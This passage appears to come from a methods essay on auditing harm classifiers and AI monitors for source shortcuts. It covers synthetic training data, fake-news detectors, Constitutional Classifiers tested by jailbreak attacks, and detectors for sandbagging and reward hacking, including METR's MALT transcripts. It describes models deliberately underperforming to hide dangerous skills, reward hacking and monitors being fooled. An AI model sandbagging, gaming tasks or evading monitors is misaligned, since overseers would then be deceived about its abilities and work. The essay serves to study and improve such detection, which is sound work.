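Some studies have measured how synthetic harmful text differs from real harmful text, and their findings suggest what an auditor should look for. One way to produce synthetic harmful text is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it generates text. For example, researchers can make a model sycophantic by subtracting its average activations on other examples from its average activations on sycophantic ones, then adding the difference during generation, scaled by a multiplier that sets the strength.

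In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used steering to make training data for detectors of four kinds of bad output. They replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered text from a small language model, OLMo-2-7B, and kept the original good examples. In each steered training set, a text's source therefore perfectly predicted its label. The test sets contained only original text.

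Stronger steering usually made responses shorter with OLMo-2-7B and longer with a 32-billion-parameter version. It also made responses more alike in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. The researchers measured this by compressing each set of responses, since repetitive text compresses better.

They also trained detectors on bad examples that the model had written in response to adversarial prompts. These are the AUROCs on the test sets:

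| Behaviour | Original bad examples | Prompted | Best steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness to a given text | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The comparison between steering and prompting is biased towards steering, because each steered figure is the best test result from 28 settings, while each prompted figure comes from one training run. Steering looks better on three of the four behaviours, but only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat prompting. Results can depend heavily on the setting. With one steering method, the AUROC for hallucination fell from 0.988 to 0.642 as the multiplier rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

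Detectors trained on either kind of synthetic data did worse than those trained on the original data, sometimes by a lot. We would expect this if they had learned to recognise synthetic text, since that skill is useless on a test set that contains none. But the training examples were also less varied, and some of the steered text may not have shown the intended behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it could have done so by also replacing the good examples with text from the same model steered the opposite way. If the detectors had then improved, the mismatch in source would have been the likely cause.

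Deshpande and colleagues warn that detectors may overfit to length and repetition, and they advise testing on an independent collection of real harmful text. When they added steered examples to the original harmful ones instead of replacing them, the detectors performed about as well as those trained on the original data, even when the steered examples were poor. Mixing may have helped by weakening the link between source and label, or the original examples may have been enough on their own.

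The vocabulary of synthetic text can also be distinctive. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models rewrite inoffensive sentences as toxic ones, then used the pairs to train systems that turn toxic text into neutral text. Because these systems rewrite toxic text rather than detect it, the results bear only indirectly on safety classifiers.

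With toxic sentences written by people, the rewriter got a combined score of 0.481 for tone, meaning and fluency. With synthetic ones, the score fell to as low as 0.322, and the paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 30%. The largest drops came when the models had started from negative reviews, mostly because of lost meaning. When the models started from the neutral half of the human-written dataset, the score fell by only 5% to 11%.

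The researchers blame a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. The most common swear word in Qwen3-32B's output appeared 15,413 times, whereas the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But the synthetic sets contained 293 to 386 different insults, not drastically fewer than the 390 in the human set. The number of different insults also didn't track performance closely. Among the sets based on the same neutral sentences, one with 293 different insults produced a better rewriter than one with 342. The evidence that vocabulary is the cause is therefore weak. Vocabulary is still worth auditing, because a detector trained on Qwen3-32B's output could probably classify much of the text correctly by looking for one word.

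How distinctive the generated text is depends partly on how readily the generator produces it. In *ToxiLab* (2024), a study of openly available models, some models produced valid hate speech at most 10% of the time when prompted, while others did so at least 85% of the time. Text from prompted models tended to be blunt and formulaic. Fine-tuning the generator on real examples made its output subtler and more varied, but it also produced duplicates, which developers should remove before splitting the data into training and test sets. Refusals left in the harmful half of the data are another cue to where the text came from.

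### A rewriting test that found no difference

Synthetic text doesn't always give different results from human-written text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chat models will translate, summarise or otherwise work on harmful material that a user gives them. Most of the material was synthetic, so the researchers checked whether this affected the results. They had uncensored language models rewrite 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled harmful, and kept the 184 rewrites that the tool still flagged.

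They then gave both versions of each post to nine chat models, with nine tasks per model, and counted the tasks on which the model produced something harmful. They report no significant differences. The largest gap was for Vicuna, which averaged 4.101 tasks with the real posts and 4.005 with the rewrites.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference that matters. Chu and colleagues give the averages but no significance test or measure of spread, so we have to assume a spread. If the difference between the two versions of a post has a standard deviation of *s* tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is

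1.96 × s / √184 = 0.14s.

If *s* is 2, the margin is about 0.29 tasks. Vicuna's true difference could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.39, so the data would rule out an effect larger than about a tenth of its average score. That seems precise enough for the check's purpose, which was to justify using synthetic text in a study of chat models.

It shows much less about safety classifiers. Suppose a guard model had equal recall on the real posts and the rewrites in the same 184 pairs, but gave different verdicts on the two versions in 20% of pairs. The margin of error on the difference in recall would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the guard could still be missing six more harmful texts in every hundred from one source than from the other. The test also wouldn't measure false alarms, because it includes no harmless posts.

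The filter may also hide the errors an auditor wants to find. It discarded 16 rewrites because the moderation tool changed its verdict after a machine rewrote the post. Discarding them was right if the rewriting removed the harm, but some may still have been harmful and the tool may have missed them because of their new style. Among the remaining 184 pairs, the tool's recall is 100% for both sources by construction. An auditor should read the discarded texts and report results with and without them.

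### Using one pipeline for both labels

Developers can avoid much of the problem by generating harmful and harmless examples in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that block help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals.

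A model without safety training wrote queries covering both lists, and then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then varied the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of this dataset to train probes and other detectors that need little compute. That version had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of them, so a detector could not predict a prompt's label from the model family that wrote it.

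Other cues can remain. The harmful and harmless texts come from different instructions, so they may differ in technical level as well as in danger. If the developers add jailbreaks to harmful queries more often than to harmless ones, the classifier can learn to spot jailbreaks and ignore what the user is asking for. It would then let through a plainly worded harmful request.

Sharma and colleagues also added harmless queries and replies from outside contractors to reduce false alarms, so the training data again included a source with only one label. If people wrote those queries, human authorship was a sign of harmlessness in training, even though real attackers are often human.

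Any such shortcut evidently didn't make the classifiers ineffective. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all dangerous queries. That result is less impressive because this version also refused many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of real user traffic. A classifier that mainly recognised machine-written text would be unlikely to do this well on both measures.

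The test data need an audit too. For harmful test prompts, Cunningham and colleagues used about 4,000 altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 successful attacks from the earlier trial. The harmless prompts came from other collections, including OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Unlike the training data, which had one source for both labels, the test data had different sources for each label, so differences between the collections could have raised or lowered the scores.

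Individual words can also become associated with one label. While Claude was writing the pairs for Wu and Wei, a program kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side, and Claude had to use those words on the other side in later pairs. Even so, pairs with "never" in only the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it in only the harmless request by 13,896. The word "own" had a similar imbalance the other way, perhaps because asking about one's own account is usually innocent. The researchers then edited many of these pairs, which cut the imbalance to 7,377 for "never" and 5,988 for "own". Each is a little over 1% of all pairs, so neither word alone would help a classifier much.

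An older dataset shows why auditors should check each topic separately. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, had GPT-3 write about 274,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. Averaged over the groups, the benign statements were only about three characters longer than the toxic ones. But for statements about women, the toxic ones were longer, at 81 characters against 64, and for LGBTQ+ people the benign ones were longer, at 111 against 96. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for women and 0.61, in the opposite direction, for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier that recognises the group could use both patterns, and an audit that pooled all the groups would miss them.

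The example sentences in the prompts also came from different sources. Hartvigsen and colleagues took the first benign ones from news articles and blogs, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, so GPT-3 may have imitated two different styles. Still, training existing classifiers on the dataset improved their performance on three collections of human-written text by 7% to 19%, so they had learned something about hate speech that applied to text from another source, even if some cues to origin remained.

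## Testing every combination of source and harm

An audit can show that the training data contain a source shortcut, but not whether the trained classifier uses it. Running the classifier on every combination of source and harm tests this directly. If the sources are people and machines, there are four combinations: harmless human text, harmful human text, harmless machine text and harmful machine text. The tester collects examples of each combination and records what share the classifier flags.

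### The within-source gap

The four results are easiest to interpret by comparing harmful and harmless texts from the same source. The *within-source gap* is

gap = share of the source's harmful texts flagged − share of its harmless texts flagged,

which is the recall minus the false positive rate for that source. A gap of 100 points is perfect. A gap of zero means that, once we know who wrote a text, a flag gives us no further information about harm. The combined classifier in the earlier example with 475 and 25 machine-written texts has a gap of zero for both sources, despite its 95% accuracy.

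Developers are most likely to leave out harmless machine text. Suppose a test set contains only the other three combinations. A classifier that flags all machine text will get every machine-written example right, and so will one that recognises harm perfectly. On machine text, the two differ only when the text is harmless, because the first flags it and the second doesn't. A larger test set of the same three kinds wouldn't reveal this difference.

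Leaving out harmless machine text can also distort conclusions about harmful machine text. *SoK* (2025), a review of machine-written phishing, scored messages for combinations of persuasion techniques. On its measure of appeals to liking, the median was higher in machine text than in human text by 0.699 for phishing messages and by 0.807 for harmless ones. The models made both kinds of message more ingratiating, and the increase was slightly larger for harmless messages. The phishing results alone would suggest that language models make phishing especially ingratiating.

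### Fake-news detectors in 2023

The best-documented example comes from fake-news detection, where "fake" corresponds to harmful and "true" to harmless. Su and colleagues used two collections of human-written articles, one of celebrity news and one of political news. They had ChatGPT write new fake articles based on the titles and descriptions of the existing fake ones. The resulting datasets are called GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++. They then trained ten detectors on true human-written articles and an equal number of fake articles, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT.

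One detector was RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. On GossipCop++, it correctly classified 80.91% of true human articles, 77.97% of human fakes and 99.88% of machine fakes. Its reported overall accuracy, which weights true human articles at half and each kind of fake at a quarter, was 84.91%, and its AUROC was 0.943. It is odd that machine fakes were so much easier to catch than human ones, which hints at a problem, but these results don't show what the problem is.

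To get the missing combination, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. RoBERTa-Large was right on only 24.24% of these. In terms of what it flagged, the results were:

| Author | True articles flagged | Fake articles flagged | Within-source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 19.09% | 77.97% | 58.88 points |
| Machine | 75.76% | 99.88% | 24.12 points |

If all four combinations count equally, the accuracy is 70.75%, about 14 points lower than the reported figure. The near-perfect result on machine-written fake articles is much less impressive because the detector also flagged three-quarters of the true machine-written ones.

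The table also shows that authorship affected the verdict almost as much as truth did. Changing the author from human to machine raised the share flagged by 56.67 percentage points for true articles and 21.91 for fake ones, an average of 39.29. Changing the article from true to fake raised it by an average of 41.50 points.

The 24-point gap depends on the threshold. RoBERTa-Large may have been able to tell true machine text from false, but with a threshold far too low for that source. Calculating the AUROC separately for each source would help show whether the gap came from the threshold or from a poor ability to tell true from false.

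Comparing false positive rates directly can also reveal a bias that the gap alone misses. On true machine articles in GossipCop++, RoBERTa-Large did worst of the ten detectors and ALBERT-Large did best, with 58.02% right. ALBERT-Large's gap was bigger for machine text (57 points) than for human text (49 points), but it flagged 42% of true machine articles and only 7% of true human ones. This difference is unfair to people who use AI to write accurate articles.

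### What the detectors had learned, and the first attempt to fix them

Su and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring dozens of features of the articles, such as punctuation, parts of speech, readability and emotional language. Most differed significantly between human-written and machine-written fakes. Machine fakes also differed more from true human articles than human fakes did, so a detector could greatly lower its training error by learning the traits of ChatGPT's writing.

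Su and colleagues tested this explanation with simpler classifiers. For GossipCop++, they trained one logistic regression on all the features and another on only those that didn't differ significantly between human and machine fakes. Recall on machine fakes fell from 95.79% to 86.51%, and recall on human fakes rose from 47.33% to 53.89%. The second classifier was barely better at telling true human articles from fake ones, although these changes in recall look like a reduction in bias. It flagged more human articles of both kinds. Accuracy on the true ones fell from 77.09% to 71.51%, so the gap between the shares of fake and true human articles flagged as fake rose only from 24.4 to 25.4 points. Su and colleagues did not report the second classifier's accuracy on true machine articles, where dropping the features might have helped more.

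Retraining the detectors with ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles added to the training data worked better. In GossipCop++, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on true machine articles rose from 24.24% to 90.70%, and its recall on human fakes rose from 77.97% to 84.46%. Across the two datasets, all ten detectors improved on true machine articles, by 32 to 66 percentage points. Only RoBERTa-Base's recall on human fakes in PolitiFact++ got worse, falling from 61.86% to 58.76%. That is a difference of three articles out of 97, so it probably means little.

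The paper misreports the number of added paraphrases. It gives 132 for GossipCop++ and 8,168 for PolitiFact++, but PolitiFact++ has only 194 true human articles to paraphrase. A follow-up paper by two of the same researchers and a third lists 132 paraphrases for PolitiFact++ and 4,169 for GossipCop++, and gives 8,168 as the number of true human articles in GossipCop++. The first paper therefore swapped the two datasets, and it seems to have reported the number of true human articles in GossipCop++ instead of the number of paraphrases.

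The first paper reports results after retraining for only two of the four combinations, true articles written by machines and fake articles written by humans. We can't calculate either gap from these results, and we can't tell from them whether retraining created a new problem with true articles written by humans.

### How the training mix changes the gaps

The follow-up paper, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), reports results for all four combinations under many training mixes. The table shows the percentage of GossipCop++ articles that RoBERTa-Large classified correctly under six of these mixes, with gaps calculated from the unrounded figures.

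| Authors of true / fake training articles | Human true | Human fake | Machine true | Machine fake | Human gap | Machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 84 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 62 | 65 |
| Human / half each | 81 | 75 | 19 | 100 | 56 | 19 |
| Human / machine | 98 | 12 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Half each / half each | 67 | 84 | 87 | 99 | 51 | 86 |
| Machine / human | 29 | 92 | 95 | 4 | 21 | −1 |
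| Machine / machine | 85 | 44 | 86 | 100 | 29 | 85 |

The second row uses the same mix as the first paper and gives similar results. The fifth row is the clearest case of a detector learning the source. Its training data contained only true articles from ChatGPT and fake articles from people. The detector correctly classified 93% of test articles of those two kinds, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. But among machine-written articles, it flagged 4.4% of the fakes and 5.3% of the true ones, which is no better than chance.

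The detector trained only on human articles had the most even results. It caught 85% of machine fakes without having seen one in training. When a third of the fake articles in training were machine-written and the true ones were still all human, recall on machine fakes rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy on true machine articles fell from 80% to 22%. Developers who worry about machine-written harm might well add examples of it to their training data, but unless they also add harmless machine text, this can make the classifier much less useful on machine text.

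Training only on human text also transferred across sources better than training only on machine text. The detector trained on human text had a gap of 65 points on machine text, while the one trained only on ChatGPT's articles had a gap of 29 points on human text, mostly because it missed more than half of the fake articles written by people.

Training on equal amounts of all four kinds gave the biggest machine gap, but the detector then flagged a third of true human articles. Retraining in the first paper may have caused similar errors, though its training mix was not necessarily the same. Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend human-only training when the detector will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on. For other kinds of news, they recommend adding some machine text, because accuracy on PolitiFact++ usually dropped less with a mixed training set.

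A detector can show a smaller drop and still perform badly. On human text in PolitiFact++, RoBERTa-Large had a gap of −7 points after human-only training and 1 point after mixed training, so neither version could distinguish true human articles from fake ones. True human articles in that collection are roughly ten times as long as the fakes, which may have made the detector less accurate, since it was trained on GossipCop++, where the lengths are similar. Results also depend on the model. DeBERTa-Base had a gap of 44 points after either kind of training.

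### Does a large machine gap mean that the detector recognises falsehood?

In both papers, ChatGPT invented the fake articles from a title and description but paraphrased the true ones from complete articles, so the kind of prompt perfectly predicted the label of each machine-written article. The follow-up notes that true and fake articles differ more in length when ChatGPT wrote them than when people did, and suggests that length alone could help to identify the machine-written fakes. Some of the 86-point gap may come from classifiers recognising which kind of prompt was used.

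This could also explain why eight of the ten detectors caught machine fakes more easily even after human-only training. The researchers attribute this to a bias against machine text. But a general bias would also cause more false alarms on true machine articles, and in most of the ten detectors the machine gap was larger than the human gap. The machine fakes may have differed more obviously from true news.

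In an older experiment with a better-matched pair, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019, *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*) had a language model called Grover answer questions about news articles, using prompts of the same form. People checked whether each answer was true, and the researchers trained a detector to identify articles that ended with a false answer. It was right 71% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 42 points if the two labels are equally common. The same type of detector could spot a single machine-written sentence in a human article with high accuracy, so style was a much better guide to who had written a sentence than to whether it was true.

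Grover is an old model and the task was different, so we can't subtract 42 from 86 to find the effect of the prompts. But testers should still copy Schuster and colleagues' design. If possible, they should produce the harmless and harmful machine texts from the same kind of prompt and decide afterwards which ones are harmful.

Even a gap between well-matched texts could come from another shortcut, such as topic or tone. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) found that misinformation detectors performed up to 39.8% worse on datasets that required factual knowledge than on a standard one. A detector that reads only the article often can't check its claims, so it has to rely on associations of some kind.

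### Why another study found machine misinformation harder to detect

Around the same time, Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took human-written misinformation and had language models paraphrase it, rewrite it to be more convincing, or write a new article from its opening sentences. Ten people then judged whether articles were factual, and so did several language models. These were the shares of false political articles that the people and GPT-4 recognised as false when ChatGPT was the writer:

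| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten to convince | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Expanded from opening sentences | 21.4% | 22.0% |

The two sets of findings are compatible because the detectors had different training. Su and colleagues trained theirs on data in which every machine-written article was fake. Chen and Shu asked general-purpose models, which had no such training, for a verdict. The prompts also differed. Chen and Shu's rewriting prompt asked for a "serious, calm and informative" style, which removes some of the signs that make people suspicious.

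Chen and Shu also measured only recall, since their dataset of machine text contains no factual articles. Lower recall doesn't necessarily mean worse discrimination. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly flagged 20% of true human articles but only 6% of true articles rewritten in the same calm style. The gap between recall and the false positive rate would be 28.6 points for the originals and 28.8 for the rewritten versions, so the rewriting would have made GPT-4 flag fewer articles without making it any worse at telling true from false. These false positive rates are hypothetical, but the results don't rule them out. GPT-4 flagged only 3.8% of human-written fake celebrity news and 5.3% of the rewritten versions, which shows how much recall can depend on a detector's general tendency to flag articles.

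Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase both true and false statements, so authorship couldn't reveal the label. They tested 17 detectors using F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On statements about COVID-19, every detector did somewhat worse on the paraphrases. The F1 of a detector based on BERT fell from 0.930 to between 0.877 and 0.922. Results were mixed on a second dataset, LIAR, but the detectors were poor at its six-way classification even on the original statements. The modest drop on COVID-19 is similar to what the follow-up found after human-only training, and much smaller than the collapse on true machine articles in the first paper.

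Das and Dodge suspect that the paraphrases sometimes misled detectors by changing the emotional tone. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh and Goyal, 2026) gives some support to this. Three fairly small language models judged articles whose style had changed but whose facts had not. Sensational or emotional rewriting did nearly all of the damage, and at worst made the models less accurate than guessing, though no less confident. Sober rewriting did little harm. This is consistent with Chen and Shu's results if a sober style reduces both correct flags and false alarms, but the two studies' results may differ just because they used different models and articles. Other evidence suggests that sober rewriting can do more harm. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes earlier work in which imitating reputable outlets lowered fake-news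 detectors' F1 by up to 38%.

Results for phishing detectors also vary. In the review mentioned above, nine of ten detectors did worse on machine-written messages than on human-written ones, and one did better. The datasets differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Overall, whether machine-written harm is easier or harder to detect seems to depend on the detector's training data and the generator's prompt.

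### Building a test set that can be trusted

The machine-written examples need checking, because a model asked for harmful text may not produce it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked language models for misleading stories and then audited 150 that an AI judge had accepted. They classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. The two annotators often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely about which were problematic.

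On a seven-point scale, three models rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points more credible than the generated stories. The gap between credible news and false claims from fact-checking archives was over 2 points. The audit changes how to interpret the smaller gap, because most of the generated stories that the models failed to reject were true. Someone who assumed the stories were false would conclude that the models were bad at detecting machine-written misinformation.

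"Machine" is also too broad a category if the classifier will see text from several models. The phishing review tested detectors on messages that different models had written from the same prompts. On DeepSeek's messages, the detector SecureNet had a recall of 7.4%, while another detector, XGBoost, had 87.8%. SecureNet did far better on messages from some other models. The test should therefore have a separate row for each important generator, with both harmful and harmless text in each.

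The rows can be sources other than people and machines, such as news outlets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular fake-news collection in which every true article comes from the Reuters news agency and every fake one from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The collection has no false Reuters articles and no true articles from the flagged outlets. The labels were so closely tied to the source that a classifier that saw only each article's subject category reached a perfect F1 of 1.000.

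Verma then removed the categories, the Reuters name and duplicate articles, but a simple text classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words left it at 0.926, because the difference in house style affected so much of the vocabulary. A more powerful classifier scored higher on the original collection, but its score dropped more when the topics changed. On LIAR, all three classifiers were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57. LIAR contains short political statements instead of articles, so the change of format may explain some of this failure. Still, there is little sign that the classifiers had learned anything about truth that applies to other data.

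The test set doesn't have to be huge. With *n* texts of each kind, the 95% margin of error on a within-source gap is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 / n),

or about 10 points for 200 texts and 4 points for 1,000. Two hundred of each would have been ample to find the problem with RoBERTa-Large, but not to show that a classifier treats two sources almost equally. The formula assumes independent texts, so several rewrites of one article shouldn't count as several texts.

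### When source is legitimate evidence

Someone might object that a classifier should use the source if machine text really is more often harmful. Suppose that 20% of the machine-written posts on a website are harmful, compared with 2% of the human ones. The odds of harm are then about 12 times as high for a machine-written post, and by Bayes' rule a classifier should take this into account. A classifier that ignored the source would make more mistakes overall.

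This is correct if the difference exists where the classifier will be used. But a classifier learns the proportions in its training data, which may be unrelated to the real ones. In the first 2023 experiment, all the machine-written training articles were fake because the researchers had asked ChatGPT only for fakes.

The assumption was more reasonable in the early days of language models. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) explains that malicious users produced most early machine-written news, so some researchers used AI-text detection to find fake news. It considers this inadequate now that language models are more common in journalism. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that, over a period ending in April 2023, machine-written articles increased by 342% on misinformation sites and by 79.4% on mainstream ones. These figures give the objection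 some support, but growth rates don't show what share of machine-written articles were false, and misinformation sites also publish true articles.

We can estimate how high that share would have to be. On machine text, RoBERTa-Large in the first paper caught 99.88% of fakes and flagged 75.76% of true articles. The version trained only on human articles caught 85.43% and flagged 20.07%. If a share *p* of machine-written articles is fake, the biased detector's extra flags are more often right than wrong only when

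14.45 × p > 55.69 × (1 − p),

which requires *p* to be above 79%. If missing a fake is ten times as bad as flagging a true article, the break-even point falls to 28%. So the biased detector could be the better choice on a site where nearly all machine-written articles are fake, or where missing a fake would be very costly.

When a smaller share of machine-written articles is fake, the biased detector wrongly flags many honest users of AI. If 20% of 10,000 machine-written articles are fake, it catches 289 more fakes than the other detector but wrongly flags 4,455 more true articles, or about 15 for every extra fake. Honest users can do little about this, since making an article more accurate doesn't change who wrote it, while someone spreading lies can disguise the source.

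Judging text by its source can do more serious harm than labelling it unfairly. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) considers posts that emergency services might use to find people who need help after a disaster. A genuine victim may use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar, so a filter that rejects machine text could suppress a real request for rescue. The same filter could miss a false rumour that a person wrote without AI.

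Source is also useful evidence only if the classifier can recognise it. Zhou and Zhan tested 14 detector configurations on short disaster posts and got AUROCs from 0.402 to 0.517, which is about the same as guessing. Human reviewers may not do any better. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants rated news articles separately for authorship and authenticity, and couldn't reliably distinguish machine-written articles from human ones.

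When the source is known and the rates of harm are well measured, an operator can account for those rates by adjusting the threshold for each source. This keeps the judgement about harm separate from the assumption about who causes it, and the operator can update the assumption as the rates change. The objection doesn't apply to a monitor that watches a single AI system, because every text has the same author.

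## Comparing suspect and honest transcripts from the same model

To stop a monitor from passing a test by recognising models, testers can take both the bad and the good examples from the same model. This is difficult because models seldom misbehave badly unless someone instructs them to, and the instruction can leave its own traces in the transcripts.

### A sandbagging detector that recognised the model

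*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A model might do this to hide a dangerous skill, so that its developer releases it with fewer safeguards. Outside evaluators often can't see a model's internal activity, so Lin and colleagues tested a lie detector that needs only text. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. A simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of deceptive and honest text. If sandbagging is a form of deception, such a classifier should detect it.

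This is the detector mentioned earlier, whose recall fell from 89% with mixed models to 2% with a single model. The 95% confidence intervals are 82% to 94% and 0% to 8%, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. The classifiers could also separate one model's honest text from another's with high accuracy, although neither contained deception.

A detector that has learned something about deception can still have low recall if a source cue pushes every score below the threshold, as in the earlier example with two language models. The honest-versus-honest result shows that model identity was a strong cue for Lin and colleagues' detector. An AUROC for the same-model pairs would show whether the detector could still rank deceptive transcripts above honest ones.

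### The three controls

Lin and colleagues recommend three controls for future work: same-model pairs, honest-versus-honest baselines and controlling for correctness. Some invented numbers show how the first two fit together. Suppose a detector flags 90% of model A's deceptive answers and 3% of model B's honest ones. The gap of 87 percentage points looks excellent. Then someone tries the detector on model A's honest answers, and it flags 88% of them. The original gap splits into two parts:

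mixed-model gap = same-model gap + honest-versus-honest gap

(90 − 3) = (90 − 88) + (88 − 3)

87 = 2 + 85.

This equation always holds, because the share for A's honest answers is added once and subtracted once. Here, only 2 of the 87 points come from distinguishing deceptive answers from honest ones.

In practice, a tester can apply the controls as follows:

1. Have one model write both the deceptive and the honest answers. Use the same questions, model version, sampling settings and output format for both, and report the false positive rate and AUROC as well as the recall. Repeat this for every model that the detector will monitor.
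2. Collect honest answers to the same questions from two models and run the finished detector on them. If it ignores model identity, its AUROC for telling the models apart should usually be within about 0.06 of 0.5 with 200 answers from each. Training a new classifier to separate the two sets is also useful, but it shows only that an identity cue exists.
3. Compare deceptive wrong answers with honest wrong answers, so that the detector can't succeed by checking whether an answer is right.

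### When suspicion tracks wrong answers

The third control deals with another confound that Lin and colleagues found, in *trusted monitoring*. A model that developers trust, usually a weaker one, reads the work of a model they don't trust. The monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between suspicion and correctness.

Evaluators already know which answers are wrong, so they need a monitor that can distinguish answers the model chose to get wrong from those it couldn't get right. Because sandbagging produces wrong answers, a monitor that flags every wrong answer can look moderately useful without making this distinction. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right when it tries and 20% when it sandbags. The monitor has 80% recall and a 30% false positive rate, but it flags all wrong answers, whether honest or sandbagged, so its within-source gap among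 them is zero. If the evaluators then test a weaker model that honestly gets 30% right, the false positive rate rises to 70%.

Even a perfect monitor's suspicion would correlate negatively with correctness, because sandbagged answers are more often wrong. With the numbers above and equally many honest and sandbagged answers, that correlation would be −0.50, so the correlation alone doesn't show how bad the problem is. Calculating it for honest answers alone removes this effect. Task difficulty is also worth checking. In *White box control at UK AISI*, an update from researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, a prompted text monitor for sandbagging seemed to get worse as tasks became harder. We would expect that from a monitor that confuses failure with deceit, though hard tasks are also harder for the monitor to follow.

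Matching transcripts on correctness can introduce a difference in question difficulty. A capable model's honest mistakes are mostly on hard questions, whereas it can sandbag on easy ones. If the tester collects wrong answers of both kinds, the detector can use difficulty as a cue. A better method is to use questions that the model sometimes gets wrong when it is trying, and to sample honest attempts at each one until one fails. This leaves fewer questions, and it can't test sandbagging on questions that the model would never honestly miss.

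### Checking whether a model is consistent with itself

As an alternative, Lin and colleagues tested *cross-context consistency*, which compares a model's answers only with one another. In *Same Question, Different Lies*, they argue that a model that lacks an ability tends to be confused in the same way each time, while a model that is pretending has to decide each time how to look weak, and these decisions aren't consistent.

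The evaluator asks the same question in several wordings, turns the answers into embeddings and averages the distances between them. The distance between two embeddings a and b is

distance = 1 − cos(a, b),

where the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. For example, three answers whose cosines with one another are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 have an average distance of 0.06. If the cosines are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, the average is 0.25, and the second set looks more like sandbagging.

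The method needs no examples of deception, so it has no training set in which source and label could be correlated. A model's usual style also matters less than in an ordinary classifier, because all the answers being compared share it. But some models vary their wording more than others, and a threshold chosen for one model could wrongly flag another, so the honest-versus-honest baseline is still worth running.

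Cross-context consistency had 67% recall at a 5% false positive rate. If 1 in 10 of the cases checked were sandbagging, about 60% of flags would be right. If 1 in 100 were, about one flag in eight would be right. Lin and colleagues say the result confirms that there is something to detect, but they consider the problem open. The method can wrongly flag a model that honestly guesses at random, because its answers will be inconsistent. It can also miss a sandbagger that follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the option after the correct one.

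### METR's natural and prompted transcripts

An agent's transcript gives a monitor much more to read than a single answer does. METR, which evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to check whether its monitors worked. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. Some of the natural runs have more than one label.

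| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking (bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints) | 103 |
| Naturally giving up despite having ample resources left | 32 |
| Naturally reasoning about the task itself | 15 |
| Other natural behaviour, such as hard-coding answers | 34 |
| Prompted sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked | 8,229 |

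METR found the natural reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and having models classify transcripts. People then reviewed each case. For the prompted runs, METR told the agent to sandbag without revealing it in its code or output. All of these runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because its raw reasoning was available and partly because other models followed the instructions much less often.

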